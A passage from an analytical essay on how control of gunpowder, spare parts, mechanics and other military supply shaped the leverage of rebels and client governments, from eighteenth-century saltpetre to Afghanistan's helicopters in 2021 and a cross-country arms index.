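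France then got around the chokepoint by increasing its own saltpetre production. It already had a centralised collection system, but had let production decline while it could import cheap saltpetre from India. In 1775, Antoine Lavoisier, the country's foremost chemist, took charge of gunpowder production. French saltpetre output rose 53 per cent, from 832 tons that year to 1,273 tons in 1784. Lavoisier also improved refining and settled on powder with 75 per cent saltpetre, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How an American Merchant, a French Official and a Pioneering Chemist Smuggled* (2025).

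Lavoisier could reorganise an industry because he had the support of a large state. A peasant movement with the same chemical knowledge would still have lacked the collectors, refineries and money. His success is therefore better evidence of how states can escape dependence than of how their subjects can.

The king had paid to improve the gunpowder industry, but this did not save him. In July 1789, a Paris crowd seized tens of thousands of muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital and store, and then went to the Bastille for gunpowder. The authorities had put much of the city's supply there, so the crowd needed only one successful attack to get it. Lavoisier's system later supplied the armies of the revolutionary government.

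Britain controlled the world's saltpetre but could still run short of gunpowder where it was fighting. In 1780 Sir Henry Clinton, the British commander in America, partly blamed his inactivity on an "acute" powder shortage. According to Barna, his troops even had to stop firing salutes.

### The American colonists had muskets but little powder

Britain had weakened the American powder industry mainly by selling powder cheaply. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) explains that the colonists let their mills decay because British powder cost less than their own, and that British laws also discouraged colonial industry. By 1775, only one mill was operating, in Pennsylvania. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* counts three, but even three could not have supplied an army.

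Britain then banned arms shipments to the colonies, and in April 1775 it sent troops to seize or destroy the military stores at Concord, Massachusetts. The expedition started the war, as the attempt to take away the colonists' supplies had convinced many of them to fight with the supplies they had.

The American colonists had a fair number of guns. Barna reports that colonies such as Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had gathered more than 42,000 muskets by early 1776, though they needed more. In May 1776, Pennsylvania's Committee of Safety ordered 500,000 musket cartridges, 300,000 of them to be filled. History News Network's *More Evidence Against Bellesiles* cites this order to dispute a claim that guns were severely scarce, since so many cartridges would have been of little use without muskets. The order does not show how many muskets there were, but it is consistent with Barna's evidence.

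Powder was a more serious problem. When Washington took command of the army besieging Boston in July 1775, he received a report of 303½ barrels. That figure counted all the powder Massachusetts had ever collected, including what its men had already fired (Bell 2014, *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Gen. Washington’s Gunpowder Supply*). On 1 August, Washington learned that the colony had only 36 barrels in reserve, and the army's whole stock came to about 90.

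Historians give different figures for how much this meant per man. Dick gives half a pound of powder. Harrington's *Ammunition Crisis at the Siege of Boston in 1775* quotes Washington's estimate of "not more than 9 cartridges a Man", compared with 60 rounds for each British soldier. An old memoir claimed that supplies once fell to four rounds per man, but Boston 1775's *John Brown’s Gunpowder for Sale* (2018) rejects this as an exaggeration.

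The first two figures are compatible. A barrel held 100 to 110 pounds, so 90 barrels held 9,000 to 9,900 pounds. That is about half a pound for each of the army's nearly 20,000 men, or about two-thirds of a pound for each of the roughly 14,000 who were fit for duty. At an ounce a shot, half a pound makes eight rounds, which is close to Washington's nine. The muskets of 1775 probably used less than an ounce, so half a pound would have made more than eight rounds, and Washington may have set some powder aside for the cannon.

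At 20 rounds a day, nine cartridges would have lasted less than half a day. The army survived because the British did not attack and other colonies sent more powder within days. By 24 August, Washington had 184 barrels. A raid on a magazine in Bermuda, aided by some of the islanders, brought in about 100 more. In terms of the chokepoint test, the Americans replaced their stock before a British attack forced them to use it.

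Merchants also gained from the shortage. That winter John Brown, of Rhode Island, offered Washington's army a ton of smuggled powder at six shillings a pound, 50 per cent more than another supplier had charged in October. He had spent a couple of weeks playing two potential buyers off against each other. Smuggling helped the rebels escape British control, but they still depended on whoever had powder to sell.

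### How much powder the Americans made themselves

The rebels tried hard to produce their own powder. Congress distributed instructions for making saltpetre and offered half a dollar a pound for it. In Maryland, according to *Bellona Gunpowder Company at Lake Roland* (2022), generous public offers led to a mill near Baltimore by August 1775 and saltpetre works in two counties the following year. But Dick notes that the new mills soon ran short of saltpetre and that their powder varied widely in quality.

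Estimates of how much the colonies produced seem to conflict. Military History Now and Revolutionary War Journal both put domestic production at about a tenth of the total, or some 100,000 pounds by the end of 1777. Barna writes that the colonies had made about one-third of what they required by 1777, and gives a figure of 2,290,877 pounds.

The difference probably depends on how one counts powder that American mills made from imported saltpetre. Barna's wording implies that the colonies made 2.29 million pounds themselves, which would be more than 20 times the other estimate. The number makes more sense as the total supply from all sources. On that assumption, the figures fit together as follows.

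| What counts as American powder | Pounds | Share of total supply |
|---|---|---|
| Powder from American saltpetre | About 100,000 | 4% |
| The same, plus stocks held in spring 1775 | About 180,000 | 8% |
| All powder from American mills, including mills using imported saltpetre | About 760,000 | 33% |

The first two rows are near the usual estimate of a tenth, and the third matches Barna's. The lower figures matter more for supply control, because a mill that depends on foreign saltpetre can stop working when shipments stop. Many American mills ran out of saltpetre in 1777.

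Most of the imported powder was French. The merchant Silas Deane worked in France with Pierre-Augustin Caron de Beaumarchais, who set up a front company to smuggle supplies. Dick credits Deane with arranging almost a million pounds of powder, while Smithsonian magazine says that France had smuggled in about two million by the end of 1777, along with 60,000 guns. The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with a total supply of 2.29 million pounds if American mills made a third of it. Even the lower estimate is several times what the rebels could have made without imported saltpetre.

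Dick estimates that up to 90 per cent of the American arms in the Saratoga campaign of 1777, and nearly all of the powder, came from France. The American victory there helped persuade France to enter the war openly.

Historians disagree about how long the shortage lasted. Dick thinks it continued throughout the war and points out that in 1780 the army could not expect enough powder to besiege New York. Barna argues that the army was generally well supplied after reforms in 1778, and warns that Washington may have asked for more than he needed in the hope of getting some. Both could be right, since Barna studied mainly infantry equipment and a siege needs enormous amounts of powder for cannon.

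### Whether the leverage was American or French

The colonists began the war largely with their own resources. They fought at Lexington and Bunker Hill and besieged the British army in Boston with powder they had stored, seized, bought or borrowed from one another. This gave them leverage, because Britain could not restore its authority in Massachusetts without a major war. It also gave France a reason to help them, since France would have gained little by arming people who could not fight.

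From 1776, however, the American rebels' ability to continue fighting depended heavily on the French government. France helped them to weaken Britain, not because it favoured popular government, and it could have stopped if its interests had changed. A revolt against a French ally would probably have received no powder.

Still, France did not control what the Americans fought for. The 1778 treaty of alliance between them barred either side from making a separate peace with Britain. In 1782 the American negotiators agreed preliminary terms with Britain without consulting the French, although the terms were not to take effect until France had settled too. By then, Britain was tired of the war and France had spent a great deal on it, so a threat to cut off powder would have been less useful than in 1777, when the rebels needed it urgently.

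The war also benefited some Americans much more than others. Independence gave power to colonial assemblies and their voters, but most women and enslaved people still could not vote. French powder helped the colonies win concessions from Britain, but it did not determine how Americans shared power among themselves.

### Mughal India and Tokugawa Japan

The Mughal emperor Akbar, who ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605, built a powerful state without a monopoly on guns or gunpowder. Frey infers from a survey of the empire by Akbar's adviser Abu al-Fazl that the state controlled only a fraction of its firearms. Soldiers and commanders probably arranged for their own powder, and the state sometimes bought more in the bazaars. The Mughals took control of saltpetre production only between the 1580s and the 1620s.

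Indian rulers had thought of a monopoly before Akbar. By the 1460s, the sultans of Bengal and nearby Jaunpur were already running saltpetre production through their chief merchants. Akbar apparently did without a monopoly because he had other advantages. Frey quotes the historian John F. Richards, who held that gunpowder was widely available by the middle of the sixteenth century and that Akbar won through organisation. Large armies of peasants with matchlock guns needed regular pay, which required an efficient tax system. Peasants with similar guns but no treasury could not compete, so access to powder alone gave them little leverage.

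A rebel who gained territory could also create a monopoly. Shivaji, who founded the Maratha state in western India in the seventeenth century while fighting the Mughals, made the purchase of saltpetre a state monopoly. Portuguese buyers then had to deal with his government. Control of the supply had passed from one ruler to another, and there is no sign in Frey's account that ordinary villagers gained.

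Japan is the best-known example of a state that is supposed to have disarmed its people. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to surrender their swords, spears and guns, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths. After the 1630s, Japan had two centuries of internal peace. But farmers kept many guns, often with official permission, to drive wild boar and deer from their fields, and they rarely took these guns to protests. Control of gunmaking can't explain why people who had guns chose not to use them in protests, so other things, such as local government, custom and fear of punishment, must have done much to keep the peace.

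The one large revolt of the period fits the supply view better. In 1637 and 1638, rebels at Shimabara, most of them peasants and many of them Christians, held an old castle against the shogun's army for several months. They had guns and used them well. The army surrounded the castle and stormed it once the rebels' food and ammunition had run low. Cutting off supplies seems to have shortened the revolt, though hunger may have mattered as much as the lack of powder.

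### What a monopoly could and could not do

State control of powder did not prevent war in England in 1642 or America in 1775, and in both cases efforts to secure military supplies added to the conflict. These examples may make monopolies look less effective than they were, because people who decided not to revolt when they lacked powder would have left few records. A fair test would compare regions with similar grievances but different access to powder, and none of these historians attempts one.

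How state control affected the length of a revolt depended on who held the stores and whether they could be replenished. A crowd could win quickly by capturing one magazine, as in Paris. Control of saltpetre mattered most in a long war, which required regular deliveries. The Shimabara rebels had no outside supplier and lost within months. Charles I and the Americans bought from foreign sellers, which allowed them to fight for years.

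The most consistent effect of a monopoly was therefore to make its opponents depend on outsiders. This dependence could severely limit a poor movement with no coast, credit or foreign allies, but it limited colonies with merchant ships and a powerful ally much less.

Illicit production worked best when people needed small amounts over a long time. The Babers could evade the crown for decades because their customers in Bristol needed much less powder than an army would. War raised demand far faster than hidden workshops could expand, and although every farmer could make saltpetre, the process was too slow for farmers to produce enough in time.

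Even a good supply of ammunition does not guarantee success. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy's ordnance bureau kept its main armies well supplied until the end, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Ordnance Bureaus*. When Robert E. Lee's army surrendered at Appomattox in 1865, each infantryman carried 75 rounds, but the men had gone three days without food.

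## Whether a supplier can disable an armed client or a rebel force

Early modern rulers could withhold gunpowder and little else. The supplier of a modern army can also withhold spare parts, mechanics, software and satellite links, so a cut-off should do more damage, and sooner. But grounding a client's aircraft might not make it sign the treaty the supplier asked for, and a client might sign while its aircraft can still fly.

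Whether a supplier can disable an armed client or a rebel force depends on that force's ability to fight, not on a ruler's need for fighters. The most detailed evidence is about governments that import arms, because their patrons keep records and rebels rarely do. Although Orwell had common people in mind, these governments run out of ammunition and spare parts in the same way.

### Afghanistan's helicopters in the summer of 2021

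The Afghan army and police collapsed in August 2021, after the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on them over two decades. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American government watchdog, investigated the causes. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), its report, describes the air force as the Afghan government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but explains that it could not keep most of its aircraft flying without foreign contractors.

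SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit that the Pentagon received in classified form in January 2021, measured the Afghan air force's dependence on contractors. Afghans did 95 per cent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-made helicopter they knew well. They did 40 per cent on two kinds of light aircraft and 30 per cent or less on everything else. Contractors did all the work on the American Black Hawk helicopter, although the air force had 152 people in posts to maintain it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2020 that the air force also relied on contractors to supply all its parts.

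American policy had deepened this dependence. Advisers had expected the Afghans to maintain the Mi-17 entirely by themselves by 2019. The Pentagon then began replacing it with the Black Hawk, partly because Russia had annexed Crimea and partly because Russian parts were hard to get. The change pushed the date for self-sufficiency back to at least 2030.

In February 2020, the United States promised the Taliban that it would withdraw its contractors along with its troops. The contractors began to leave in the spring of 2021, and SIGAR (2021) describes the events that followed.

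| | Before | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract mechanics, all types except the Mi-17 | 409 | 101 |
| Contract mechanics for Black Hawks | 198 | 56 |
| Black Hawks ready to fly | 77% | 39% |
| AC-208 attack aircraft ready to fly | 93% | 63% |

The earlier figures cover April for mechanics and April and May for aircraft. General Sami Sadat, a former Afghan commander, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months, which is close to the June figure.

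A simple model shows why readiness fell so quickly. Let b be the share of working aircraft that break down each week and m the share of broken aircraft that mechanics repair each week. Readiness settles at the level where repairs keep pace with breakdowns:

Readiness = m ÷ (m + b)

At 77 per cent readiness, m is about 3.3 times b. If repairs fell in proportion to the number of Black Hawk contractors, to 28 per cent of their former level, readiness would settle at about 49 per cent. Actual readiness was ten points lower. Heavier use probably explains some of the difference, since every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. Battle damage also took longer to repair. According to the former army chief Haibatullah Alizai, contractors had been able to fix a Black Hawk in 24 hours, but after June a damaged one had to go to Dubai for weeks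 or months.

Training Afghan mechanics would have helped only to a limited extent, because mechanics also need parts and some repairs need a specialised workshop. The air force had more than enough qualified AC-208 mechanics at every level, yet the aircraft's readiness fell by 30 points. It had several times as many Mi-17 mechanics as it needed, but 24 of its 56 Mi-17s were in long-term maintenance.

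### How the loss of aircraft reached the infantry

Ground troops needed the helicopters because the Taliban had cut many of the roads. The government had scattered its forces across hundreds or even thousands of checkpoints, and aircraft were the only way to resupply some of them or evacuate their wounded. A resident of Badghis province said that soldiers there surrendered because they had no water or bullets. In Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, a garrison that had been under siege for a week resisted the Taliban's attack for an hour and a half.

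The army lacked a way to deliver ammunition, although the country as a whole had not run out. The United States issued it more than two million 7.62 mm cartridges between April and June 2021, at 75 cents each. Former officials told SIGAR that they did not know what was in their depots. American-funded contractors ran the computerised inventory, and after they left, Afghan staff had almost no way to read it. The endurance formula has to start from the number of rounds a soldier can reach, which may be zero even when the warehouses are full.

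This therefore cut off maintenance and transport more than ammunition. The United States kept paying for supplies and tried to support the mechanics through video calls and a parts depot in another country.

### Morale and politics as rival explanations

Supply cannot explain the whole Afghan collapse. Afghan forces abandoned 200 checkpoints in Kandahar in December 2020, months before the contractors left. By then they had lost most of their American air support. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before it signed its agreement with the Taliban.

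SIGAR's interim report *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) called the American decision to withdraw the single most important cause of the collapse, mainly because it destroyed morale. Many soldiers had gone unpaid for months and saw little reason to die for President Ashraf Ghani's government. Ghani kept replacing commanders and often appointed loyalists. In some units, most of the listed soldiers were absent. The last finance minister claimed that at least 80 per cent of the 300,000 men on the books were not there, although other former officials disputed this.

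Most districts changed hands through negotiation, and each surrender made the next more likely. Taliban commanders telephoned outposts or sent village elders to offer safe passage in return for weapons, and some also offered money.

The fall of Kabul is the best evidence that morale mattered. A squadron commander arrived there on 14 August with 12 working attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. After Ghani fled the next day, they had no government to fight for, and anyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

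Still, supply affected morale. The elders who negotiated surrenders in Laghman province told soldiers that no reinforcements were coming, and the soldiers believed them partly because they had seen how seldom help arrived. A shortage can therefore end resistance before ammunition runs out. A garrison that might hold out for a week if it expected a helicopter has good reason to accept an offer on the first day if it expects no help.

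Mohammad Najibullah, an earlier Afghan president backed by the Soviet Union, stayed in power for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield told SIGAR that this was largely due to Najibullah's leadership. But Moscow also kept sending him weapons, fuel and food until the end of 1991. He lost power in April 1992, four months after those supplies stopped, although his leadership had not changed. Defections by his allies brought him down, but by then he had less to pay them with.

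The withdrawal of contractors clearly crippled the Afghan air force and probably hastened the army's defeat. It is much harder to say whether the army would have survived with its helicopters, because the United States also withdrew its troops and political backing and ended most of its airstrikes.

### The same rifle on both sides of the war

The Taliban fought mainly with rifles, machine guns, rockets and home-made bombs, along with a few small armed drones. They had no aircraft fleet that a foreign contractor could ground. Because they were usually the attackers, they could often wait until they had enough ammunition.

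The Taliban also had several sources of supply. They took the weapons of every outpost that surrendered. A former deputy national security adviser told SIGAR that Afghan corps commanders routinely reported ammunition as used and vehicles as destroyed, then sold them. The Taliban depended on foreigners too, above all for refuge in Pakistan, but no single supplier could have stopped them from shooting.

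Simple weapons do not necessarily protect their users from a cut-off. Local militias on the government's side also had simple weapons, but many of them had little ammunition. Atta Mohammad Noor, a former governor who led one of these forces, asked how his men could win "with old AK-47s and no bullets". Ghani's government had been reluctant to arm them. His national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, said that heavily arming militias would have created the conditions for a civil war.

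The militias had the same kind of rifle as the Taliban but fewer places to get cartridges. The government, which was losing its own supplier, withheld supplies from these potential allies because it feared them as rivals. The militias were also weak because many of their leaders had lost followers during two decades of comfort, and some leaders were among the first to flee. But the comparison suggests that simple arms make a force hard to disable only if it has more than one source of ammunition.

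### Why Iran's American aircraft kept flying

Iran's air force lasted far longer than Afghanistan's after losing its supplier, even though the cutoff was far more abrupt. The shah had bought hundreds of American combat aircraft, including 79 F-14 fighters, among the most complex in the world. After the revolution of 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts and its technicians went home. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iranian pilots responded with large air raids the next day.

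The embargo badly weakened Iran's air force. By the mid-1980s, most Western estimates held that Iran could fly around 100 combat aircraft or fewer, out of the more than 400 it had before the revolution. Yet Iran fought Iraq for eight years, and some of its F-14s were still in service four decades after the last American delivery. In the 2000s the United States destroyed many of its own retired F-14s to keep parts from reaching Iran.

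Iran had advantages that the Afghans lacked. The shah had stockpiled parts and trained thousands of technicians. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and Iran bought parts on the black market and, early in the war, in Israel.

Iran could also fly its aircraft less. In the readiness formula, b depends on how hard a force uses its aircraft, so an air force that saves its best fighters for important missions can keep them usable for years with few repairs. The Afghans could not do this because their outposts needed daily flights for food, ammunition and evacuation. Iran's infantry did not depend on the F-14 for ammunition, and Iran could buy simpler weapons from countries such as China and North Korea.

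Iran's large stock and skilled mechanics therefore slowed a decline that might otherwise have been sudden. The embargo weakened Iran but did not make it obedient. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air-defence missiles, largely in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Iran's need for weapons gave Washington leverage, but Iran also had leverage through its influence over the hostage-takers.

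### Whether threats and promises change a client's policy

Iran was an enemy by then, so its case is of little use for understanding how suppliers influence their friends. John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) examined 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change a recipient's behavior. He coded each attempt as a success or a failure, then used a logit model, which estimates how factors alter the odds of success. He considered 16 possible factors, including the kind of attempt, the recipient's government and the state of the wider world.

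Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States:

- offered promises or rewards;
- wanted a change in foreign policy;
- dealt with a civilian government;
- supplied more of the recipient's arms;
- acted in the first half of the cold war, when it was generally more powerful.

The effect of America's share of the recipient's arms is what we would expect from Catrina's account of dependence. The success of rewards is harder to reconcile with the supply view, because it suggests that offering weapons works better than taking them away. Selection may explain part of this difference, since a government can offer rewards when it expects the recipient to agree and save threats for difficult cases.

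The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that wants fewer arms sales, reports that Sislin counted 80 successes, or 42 per cent. It objects that 30 of them were purchases. In 20 cases the United States got access to military bases, in five it got raw materials, and in five it persuaded a country to buy more American weapons. Excluding these 30 cases, the success rate falls to 31 per cent.

The objection is reasonable, but the lower figure is probably too low. The calculation removes 30 successful purchases but keeps any failed attempts to make one. If there were 20 failed attempts, removing them too would raise the rate to 35 per cent. Access to a base is also a real concession, even if the United States paid for it in weapons.

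None of these percentages measures the full political value of supply. A client may avoid doing something because it expects its patron to object, which leaves no attempt at influence to count. Patrons may also not make demands they expect to fail. Keith Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, separated bargaining power from what he called structural and hegemonic power. A list of demands and answers mainly captures bargaining power.

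Kinsella looked for this quieter influence in his study of rival states. His model multiplies arms deliveries by dependence, because he expected dependence to matter through its effect on a state that is receiving weapons. A simplified version is:

Conflict = usual level + A × (p − qD)

Here A is the volume of arms, D is dependence on a few suppliers, p is how much each unit of arms emboldens the client, and q is how strongly dependence restrains it. Suppose A is 10, p is 1 and q is 0.8. With D at 0.25, the arms add 8 points of conflict, and with D at 0.75 they add only 4. If deliveries stop, A is zero and dependence no longer restrains the client in this version of the model, because the restraint comes from what the client still has to lose.

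The Stimson Center similarly argues that a complete embargo may leave a client with no choice but to find another supplier, while a narrow suspension is less likely to make switching worthwhile. It also notes a contradiction in the familiar argument that if America does not sell the weapons, someone else will. If the client could replace them so easily, selling them would give America little influence.

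### When the patron needs the client

Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist, argues that arms relationships can constrain patrons as well as clients. A patron often sends weapons to show that it stands behind a government, so withholding them can look like abandonment to its other allies. A later Cato Institute commentary goes much further, claiming that American arms give leverage only to the recipients, who use it to get more arms. This overstates the case, since Sislin found dozens of successes even without the purchases.

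In 2020, the United States wanted President Ghani's government in Afghanistan to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners. Ghani's officials objected that the prisoners were one of their last bargaining chips, but they gave way under pressure that included a threat to withhold aid. The release weakened the government, and press reports suggest that most of the prisoners went back to the war.

American officers also spent years urging Ghani to close his most exposed checkpoints, with much less success. The analyst Jonathan Schroden told SIGAR that Ghani could resist because the United States kept reinforcing and resupplying the checkpoints. Although Ghani depended almost completely on the United States, not every American threat was believable, because punishing him over this would have meant letting Afghan soldiers die and territory fall to the Taliban.

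Ghani, like soldiers whom a ruler cannot replace, had bargaining power only as long as the US government thought the war worth fighting. Many Afghan leaders believed their country was too important for the Americans to leave, so they ignored repeated warnings and made few plans for managing alone.

### The leverage of countries that export drones

Armed drones have given newer exporters, such as Turkey, China and Iran, a chance to seek this kind of influence. Their drones cost much less than fighter jets, and buyers do not have to train fighter pilots. But the larger models still need ground stations, cameras, guided munitions and regular maintenance. In 2019, American inspectors reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was fully fit for missions. Poor maintenance had caused this, even though nobody had imposed an embargo on Iraq.

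Exporters may depend on suppliers of their own. Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carried a Canadian camera. Canada suspended exports of the camera in October 2020, while Azerbaijan was using the drone against Armenian forces, and Turkey switched to one from a Turkish company. Similarly, Russia bought attack drones from Iran in 2022, then built its own factory to make them, which left Iran with less to withhold.

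Suppliers have even less control over small commercial drones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other buyers. China's later export restrictions on drone parts could matter more, because Ukrainian workshops that assembled their own drones still relied heavily on Chinese components.

These cases are better evidence of whether drones keep flying than of whether their buyers obey the exporters. In none of them did a buyer publicly change its policy because an exporter threatened to ground its drones. A government at war can also buy from several exporters at once, as Ethiopia reportedly did in 2021, which makes it hard for any one of them to demand much.

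### How rebels replace what they lose

Rebels have no official supplier, so they combine whatever sources they can find. Jennifer Hazen's *What Rebels Want* (2013), a study of armed groups in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire, argues that these groups' options in war depend on supply networks that are often fragile. A group with a generous sponsor can plan an offensive, while one that relies on captured cartridges may have to fight where it can capture more.

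In the summer of 2003, during Liberia's civil war, the rebel group LURD attacked the capital, Monrovia, several times. Its attacks slowed when ammunition ran short and resumed after more, including mortar shells, arrived from neighbouring Guinea. President Charles Taylor went into exile that August, and LURD's leaders received posts in a transitional government. Guinea's supplies helped the rebels win these concessions, but Taylor was also facing a war crimes indictment, a second rebel group and heavy American pressure.

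A sponsor can also end a revolt. In the early 1970s, Iran supported Kurdish rebels in Iraq with weapons, artillery and access to its territory. In March 1975, the shah made a deal with Iraq over the two countries' disputed border and abandoned the Kurds, whose revolt collapsed within weeks. This is unusually good evidence, because the shah abandoned the Kurds to get a border settlement and not because they were already beaten. It still does not isolate the effect of supply, since Iranian gunners who had fought alongside the rebels left when the supplies stopped. The American rebels, sustained by French gunpowder, faced a similar risk, but Britain made France no comparable offer.

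Rebels depend less on suppliers when they capture weapons or make their own. Both sources were important in Myanmar after the army seized power in February 2021. Many of the new resistance groups started with hunting guns and weapons from improvised workshops. They bought others from traffickers, took some from soldiers, and received training and arms from ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades. The workshops helped people start fighting before they had a sponsor, but were much less able to supply enough reliable ammunition for a long war. In the early years, many groups had more volunteers than guns.

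In October 2023, an alliance of three ethnic armies began an offensive in the north. It captured dozens of towns and large stocks of military equipment, and in August 2024 it took Lashio, the site of a regional army headquarters. China, which wanted stability and trade along its border, then put pressure on the rebels by closing crossings and cutting off goods and electricity. It also pressed the United Wa State Army, a powerful armed group with close Chinese ties that had long supplied the others with weapons. In August 2025, the Wa leaders said they would stop supplying their allies.

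The rebels made real concessions. One group returned Lashio to the army in April 2025, before the Wa announcement, and another agreed that October to a ceasefire and to withdraw from two towns. Ammunition was only part of the pressure on them. China could also threaten their trade and their leaders' safety, and Myanmar's army was by then using more drones and conscripts. China had the most influence over the groups it could isolate, and the Arakan Army, which fought mainly in the west, far from the Chinese border, continued its own campaign.

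A movement with many small sources of weapons is harder for an outsider to shut down. But captured weapons go first to the fighters who capture them. Judging by Marsh's work on the form of insurgencies, this can loosen the leaders' control, just as privately bought rifles do.

### How soon a cut-off takes effect

How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on what the supplier withholds and on what the user has already stored or learned. The times below are rough, and each comes from only one or two wars.

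| What the supplier withholds | Time until serious effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A remote service, such as a satellite link | Immediate | Starlink near Crimea, 2022 |
| Ammunition for a force under siege | Days to weeks | Afghan outposts, 2021 |
| Mechanics for aircraft that the user cannot repair | About a month | Afghan Black Hawks, 2021 |
| A rebel army's only major sponsor | Weeks | Iraqi Kurds, 1975 |
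| Parts for aircraft, when the user has mechanics and large stocks | Years | Iran after 1979 |
| New rifles for people who already have some | Decades | Old rifles in many wars |

A supplier can disable a force fastest by withholding a remote service, because the user cannot stockpile it. In 2022, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Ukrainians had the terminals and the explosives, but without the signal they could not guide their boats to the target.

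Complexity alone is a poor guide to how long a weapon will last. The F-14 was at least as hard to maintain as the Black Hawk, but Iran had years' worth of spare parts and its own technicians. Cartridges are simple, but a surrounded garrison can use up its supply in an afternoon. In these wars, the conditions of the chokepoint test mattered more than the weapon's complexity.

A supplier probably has the best chance of changing a client's policy when suspending deliveries would hurt the client soon but leave it time to give in and have them resumed. If the client would collapse within weeks, the supplier can destroy it but may be unable to threaten it convincingly, because the supplier would lose the ally it wants to influence. A client that could last for years has time to find other sellers.

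## What cross-country statistics show about arms and democratization

A handful of wars can't establish how weapons usually affect popular leverage, because luck, leadership and geography also influence what happens to any one air force or rebel army. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) looked for an average effect by comparing the arms of every independent state between 1820 and 2010 with the dates on which autocracies became democracies.

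The main question is whether people can fight a government that is willing to shoot, or at least keep protesting against it. Later research was about whether modern arms also reduce a ruler's need for soldiers.

### How the index counts weapons

The 2025 version of their data set covers 29 weapons in seven categories.

| Category | Number of weapons | Least advanced | Most advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
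| Small arms | 7 | Flintlock musket | Assault rifle |
| Machine guns | 2 | Hand-cranked gun | Automatic gun |
| Artillery | 5 | Smoothbore field gun | Gun that absorbs its own recoil |
| Tanks | 5 | Tank of the First World War | Third-generation battle tank |
| Fighter aircraft | 7 | Early aircraft | Fifth-generation jet |
| Combat helicopters | 2 | First generation | Second generation |
| Armed drones | 1 | Armed drone | Armed drone |

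Hariri and Wingender began collecting the data to study repression, so they left out ballistic missiles, which governments rarely use at home. A revised version in *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) covers 31 weapons, including ballistic missiles. This makes it a broader measure of military power but probably a slightly worse measure of repression.

For each weapon, country and year, the data contain a 0 if the state has not adopted the weapon, a 1 if it uses the weapon, and a 9 if it has replaced the weapon with a better one in the same category. France adopted effective breech-loading artillery in 1877, so its code for that weapon changes from 0 to 1 that year. The code becomes 9 in 1898, when France adopted a gun with a recoil mechanism.

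The index is the number of weapons that a state either uses or has moved beyond:

Arms index = number of weapons coded 1 + number of weapons coded 9

A state whose best weapons are assault rifles, automatic machine guns and Second World War-type tanks scores 7 + 2 + 2 = 11.

This method gives a state seven points for having assault rifles but only two for having the latest attack helicopters, because small arms went through more stages. Hariri and Wingender acknowledge that there is no agreed way to weigh one category against another. The uneven weighting matters less for recent decades, because they assume that every state had box-magazine rifles and machine guns by 1945. Eight of the 29 points are therefore the same for every state after that date, and most of the remaining differences in scores come from tanks, aircraft and helicopters.

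The index also ignores quantity, so one tank counts as much as a thousand. Hariri and Wingender reply that armies usually replace old weapons quickly once they adopt a new one. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years. This defence works better for rifles, which every soldier needs, than for fighter jets, since a small state may buy only a few dozen.

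Finally, the coding rules never lower a state's score, even for Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only the small arms of its police.

### Weapons spread faster than wealth

In 2010, the poorest countries had lower incomes per head than the richest countries had in 1820. But according to Scientia, the poorest countries had on average adopted as many of the weapons by 2010 as the rich countries had by the 1960s.

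Outside western Europe, many rulers could buy modern arms while demands for reform were still weak, a mismatch Hariri and Wingender call a "coercive imbalance". *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, their Journal of Politics summary of a companion article from 2024, contrasts this with western Europe, where weapons and civilian technology advanced together. Rulers there got better guns at about the same time as their subjects became richer and more politically demanding.

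Fear of other states seems to explain much of the arms buying. The 2025 paper examined how long states took to adopt a weapon after it first appeared anywhere. After allowing for permanent differences between countries, a state adopted a weapon about 3.2 years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it within ten years of its introduction, and about 2.5 years sooner if it had itself been at war in that decade. A ruler may therefore buy tanks because of a hostile neighbour and still have them when protests break out at home.

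### What happens when people resist

To see whether these weapons affect popular movements, Hariri and Wingender used a list of resistance campaigns since 1900. After adjusting for income per head, they divided autocracies into those with arms more advanced than the median and those with less advanced arms, so a poor state with second-generation tanks could count as better armed than a rich state with the same tanks. They then followed each country from five years before a campaign began to five years after.

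In autocracies with less advanced arms, a resistance campaign raised the chance of democratization one year later by about 15 percentage points, and the chance stayed higher than usual for the next four years. In autocracies with more advanced arms, the effect after one year was small and statistically insignificant, and it was close to zero after that. If an autocracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, a campaign would raise this to about 17 per cent if the ruler had less advanced arms, but would barely change it if the ruler had more advanced ones.

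One sentence in the paper attributes the weak effect to countries with "less advanced" arms, but the rest of the passage makes clear that it should read "more advanced".

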